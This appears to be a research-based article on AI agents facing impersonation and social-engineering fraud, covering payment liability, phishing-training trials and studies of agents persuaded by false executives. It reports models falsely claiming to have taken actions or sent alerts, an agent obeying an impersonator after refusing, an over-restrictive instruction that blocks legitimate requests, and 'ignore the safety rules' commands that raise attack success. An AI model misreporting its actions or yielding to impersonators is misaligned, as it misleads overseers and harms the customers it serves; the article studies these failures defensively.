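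The dispute between a customer and the company that supplied the agent is the least settled. Suppose Harlow's customer told its agent to confirm every change of bank details, and the agent did so by emailing the intruder. The supplier could say the agent did as instructed. The customer could reply that any sensible person would have taken "confirm" to mean calling the number on file. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Clorox and Cognizant are in a similar dispute over a human help desk.

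British law is also unsettled. The rule that Philipp could not use applies when an agent gives the payment instruction, but it may not cover AI agents. It developed for agents who defraud the customers they act for, and an AI agent deceived by an impersonator is not trying to defraud anyone. If the agent uses the customer's login, the bank may also see only what looks like an ordinary instruction from the customer.

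The reimbursement rules also fit awkwardly, because they define a scam as a criminal deceiving a consumer into authorizing a payment. If the criminal deceives only the agent, the consumer may never have seen the request. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat deceiving an agent the same as deceiving a consumer, which could be expensive for banks because agents can make many payments quickly. Ashfords reports that in July 2026 the British government asked for views on whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents.

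Until courts or regulators decide, an American company can improve its legal position by giving its bank the agent's payment limits in writing, because the bank cannot enforce limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. Under Article 4A, a bank that accepts an unauthorized payment in breach of a written limit generally cannot make the customer bear the loss, provided the bank received the limit in time to act on it and the limit did not conflict with their agreement.

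## Training, suspicion and the freedom to refuse

A payment limit works even when nobody suspects fraud. Companies also count on employees to notice a false request, ask a colleague about it, report it, and refuse when a supposed superior insists. Software doesn't enforce these checks. They depend on employees' judgment, and on abilities and motives that people usually have and an AI agent may lack.

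| Defense | What it assumes of an employee | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness training | Remembering the lesson when a false request arrives | Written instructions, or further training of the model |
| Noticing that a request is out of character | Memory of colleagues and a sense of what is normal | A record of past dealings with the sender |
| Asking a colleague | Time to reflect and someone to ask | A route for passing the request to a person |
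| Reporting | Concern about what happens if nobody does | A tool that sends an alert |
| Refusing a superior | Confidence that the company will not punish a refusal | A rule that the requester's rank changes nothing |

Fear of losing the company's money will lead a clerk to check a request, but fear of annoying the chief executive may discourage the clerk from checking.

### Training people to be suspicious

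Researchers at the University of Twente, whose test calls persuaded staff to install software, also sent strangers to employees' offices to ask for their electronic keys. Without a warning, 59% of employees handed over the key, compared with 37% of those who had received information about recognizing scams. The benefit disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the visit. The results appear in a summary by one of the researchers, published by CREST, a British center for research on security threats.

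In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, only 3% predicted that they would give a stranger their key. In an experiment, a much larger share of people did. The two groups may have been different people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people greatly overestimate how suspicious they would be. A manager who expects staff to spot impostors by common sense may be making the same mistake.

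Two much larger trials tested the usual commercial form of training, in which a company sends its staff fake phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who falls for one. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each received eight fake emails. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half did not.

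The half with training clicked more often (3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half) and more often took a dangerous step such as entering a password (2,730 times, compared with 2,155). False confidence may be the reason, since 43% of questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the page was also optional, so compulsory training might have a different effect.

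A warning at the top of the email worked much better. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while groups of the same size clicked 1,427 times with a short warning and 1,289 times with a detailed one. The warning appears at the moment of decision, so the employee doesn't have to remember anything. But the company put warnings only on its own fake emails, so some staff may have learned to recognize an exercise.

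*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzes an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees who clicked on a fake email saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

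The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password and 31% for one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had failed at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference either. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but did not finish it. The difference may partly reflect who chose to finish, although finishing a static page brought no such benefit.

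Some employees are also more susceptible to phishing than others. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. Someone who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. But clicking and then seeing the training lesson still seemed to make another click more likely, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that urged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

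These trials are weaker evidence about impersonation than their size suggests, because they used mass emails with links or attachments. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues had planned a fake email from its chief executive but canceled it after it caused confusion among staff. Help-desk staff are even harder to train because they would have to learn "to not be helpful and supportive" toward a manipulator, as Verizon put it in a passage quoted by Ucar.

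### Instructing and training an agent

The simplest way to train an agent is to write the lesson into its instructions. The agent receives them in every conversation, so the lesson does not fade, unlike the effect of the Twente warnings, which seemed to fade after two weeks. But an agent may not follow its instructions, and Varonis's agent gave credentials to someone posing as a colleague despite strict ones.

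He and colleagues used their 160 Chinese scenarios to compare written instructions with two kinds of training on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. They had another model write and select the instructions to get the best ones they could.

| Version of the model | Attacks that succeeded | Checkable claims it verified | False statements that it had done something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 9.9% | 120 |
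| With the selected instructions | 73.8% | 18.2% | 238 |
| Trained to imitate responses that scored well | 56.3% | 21.5% | 89 |
| Trained with rewards and penalties | 38.8% | 24.7% | 37 |

Instructions made the model check more often, but they also nearly doubled its false statements about its actions. Training with rewards and penalties increased checking and reduced false statements. This suggests companies should prefer a model whose developer has trained it against impersonators over one that relies on a stern warning in its instructions. A much larger model may need less help, as GPT-5.4's response to a written warning suggested.

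Training improved the agent's result by 45 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for staff at UC San Diego Health. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent was in a simulator while the hospital staff were doing their normal jobs. But some of the advantage is probably real, since an employee can close a lesson after a few seconds, while training changes the model itself and therefore every copy of it.

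An agent's training is also easier to evaluate than an employee's. Ho and colleagues needed a control group because a month with few failures might only mean that month's fake email was unconvincing. A company can send an agent the same false requests with and without a new instruction, which it cannot do with an employee who has already seen them.

### Do agents lack the context that makes people suspicious?

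In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan argue that agents lack human defenses more basic than training. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse because people weigh the context of a request, including what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is proper in their job. People also remember who has dealt with them honestly before, and they have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong.

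Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all this context to similarities between pieces of text. Developers have also trained models to give answers and to please, so a model will make a decision where a worker might say, "let me ask my boss." They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people".

Missing context can be dangerous. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused someone impersonating its owner, then obeyed the same person in a new chat channel that had no record of the refusal. A human assistant would probably have remembered, but an agent without a stored history starts every conversation without that context. New employees have a milder form of this problem. The Twente researcher found that young staff with only a few years of service were the most vulnerable to phishing emails, perhaps because they had not yet learned what was normal.

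A company can supply much of the missing history. An agent that handles Harlow Packaging's invoices could search years of emails in seconds and find that Harlow has never changed banks. Priya might not know that if she joined last year. But the sender must not be able to edit the record, and the record does not help when the false request looks normal. Even someone with a good memory would find it hard to recognize an intruder who continues a real email thread from Helen's mailbox.

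Ucar says that a small technical mistake usually gives away a false help-desk call, such as naming the company's ticketing system but getting its version wrong, and that the calls cluster around shift changes, when temporary staff answer the phones. Both observations come from a vendor that published no figures for them. If they are correct, agents have some advantages over human staff, because agents don't change shifts and software can compare technical details on every call.

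The claim that models are far more gullible than people is harder to accept. Schneier and Raghavan give no measurements to support it, and their confidence that most people can usually "smell a scam" resembles the predictions in the Dutch survey. They concede that people are often fooled, and give the example of a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Those managers had colleagues, procedures and plenty of context. By contrast, the voice agents in the fictional bank test resisted all 33 callers who posed as branch managers.

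Models react to some signs that something is wrong, though not always usefully. When the impersonators in He and colleagues' study added blunt commands to ignore the safety rules, their success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the commands made the attack obvious. But the same addition raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%, so a careful impersonator would decide whether to include the commands based on the model.

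### Authority and persuasion in language models

The best-known early evidence that models respond to social pressure is now mainly of historical interest. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether seven persuasion techniques from psychology made GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, more likely to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. In the authority version, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help (Schneier, *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, 2025). Across all seven techniques, compliance rose from about 33% to 72%.

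Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues replaced that study in May 2026 with a larger one, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models worked through a request step by step before answering. Each persuasive message had a neutral counterpart of similar length and tone.

Persuasion raised a model's compliance with requests about regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. An appeal to authority, in which a famous scientist asked instead of a stranger, raised it from 25% to 35%. Getting the model to grant an easier request first raised it more, from 47% to 83%. Impersonators do something similar when they begin by requesting a small payment.

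Extra reasoning is the closest thing a model has to time to reflect, but it did not make these models immune. They sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was flattering them. The increase was much smaller than in 2025, but the models and most of the requests had changed, so it is unclear how much reasoning helped.

These results apply only loosely to impersonation. The models had no tools, and the researchers chose drugs that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so persuasion could change the outcome. A request for drug instructions is also objectionable whoever makes it, whereas a false executive usually asks for something the real one could have asked for. In the test of AI reviewers with written criteria, threats and emotional appeals raised the rate of wrong approvals by no more than about three percentage points.

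Rank at work has a smaller effect. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents unequal jobs, such as chief financial officer and accountant, and had one try to change the other's mind. In another test, one agent made an unsafe request, sometimes one as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The researchers then repeated the conversations with an instruction not to let rank matter.

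| Model | Persuaded by a junior | Persuaded by a superior | By a junior, with the instruction | By a superior, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 15.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

All six models tested were easier for superiors to persuade than for juniors, but only by a few percentage points, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests from superiors and 5.2% of those from juniors. Another model graded the conversations, and people agreed with its grades only about 80% of the time, so gaps this small deserve caution.

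The instruction almost removed the effect of rank in GPT-5, but it did so by making the model nearly impossible for anyone to persuade. That would be a poor trait in an agent that needs to accept new bank details when a real supplier proves they have changed. In the two small models, the instruction left most of the effect in place.

### Refusing a superior

An employee who refuses an executive's request risks embarrassment or a damaged career. Schneier and Raghavan note that people sometimes obey superiors even when they believe an order breaks the rules. A company can promise not to punish anyone for delaying a payment to check it, but staff will believe the promise only if executives accept these delays gracefully.

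An agent has no career to protect, which is an advantage, but it can defer without fear. Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models "are simply copying" the dynamics of real human conversations. A model that has learned from many exchanges in which juniors give way may do the same.

Pressure can also reach an agent through the people who maintain it. Suppose an executive dislikes waiting while an agent confirms a payment and tells the IT department to relax the agent's instructions. If the employee who maintains the agent complies, every later impersonator benefits from the weaker checks. The company should therefore protect that employee's right to refuse too, and require a second person to approve changes to the instructions.

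### Asking for help and reporting

Reporting has the most encouraging evidence of any human defense. In Lain and colleagues' trial, about 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that a phishing email that reached 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month trial, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email reported more.

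The reports were correct 68% of the time, which was good enough because software sorted them first. Of 7,191 reports about emails outside the exercise, people had to judge only 689, or about 1.5 a day.

Reporting is less dependable elsewhere. University staff in Hydari and colleagues' study reported only 5.6% of the fake emails, and eight of the 102 tax employees in the 2007 test reported the suspicious call. Impersonators who phone one person at a time also avoid the large group of recipients that makes email reporting fast.

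An agent could report every odd request without tiring or worrying about looking foolish. But there seems to be no published study of how often agents report impersonators or pass doubtful requests to a person. Instagram's recovery assistant handled attackers' requests for 44 days before Meta discovered the breach.

The results of He and colleagues also suggest that refusing an attack and recognizing it are separate skills. With their warning, GPT-5.4 gave in to almost no attacks, but it still identified them at about the 40th turn on average, the same as without the warning. An agent that declines a payment without recognizing the fraud protects the money but has nothing to report, and the impersonator can move on to another target.

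An agent may also say it has raised an alarm when it has not. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 false statements about its own actions in 160 conversations, and even GPT-6 made 54. A company should therefore count the alerts that reach its security team, not those the agent says it sent.

When a callback fails or an employee declines a reset prompt, the payment or reset system can automatically alert the security team without waiting for the agent to flag it. The agent can also report its own suspicions, but someone has to review them. If it handled 50,000 messages a month and flagged 2% of them, staff would receive 1,000 alerts a month. At five minutes each, these would take about 83 hours to read, and tired staff might start dismissing them.

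### Containing manipulation

OpenAI accepts that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit the harm it can do. It says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, separate software looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to an outside party. When it finds one, it either shows the user what the agent would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human worker would need in the same job and to give the agent those controls.

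According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. It is inaccurate in at least one respect, because copies of a model share their weaknesses. That is a reason to contain agents more tightly, since a company cannot count on another copy to be more suspicious.

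OpenAI disagrees with Schneier and Raghavan more about the future than about what to do now. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker, but says using one will not always be practical or affordable. Schneier and Raghavan doubt that better reasoning alone will give models a human grasp of context, and do not know whether anyone can build a model immune to prompt injection. Vijjini and colleagues found that larger models defer less to rank, which slightly supports OpenAI's view, but the 2026 persuasion results show that step-by-step reasoning is not enough by itself.

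Schneier and Raghavan recommend training today's agents narrowly for one job and having them pass anything else to a manager. This suits a restaurant, where almost every customer wants food, but is harder to apply at a help desk, where honest callers routinely ask for exceptions to the normal login. Unless a registered device or saved code settles most of those requests first, the agent would have to pass nearly all resets to a person.
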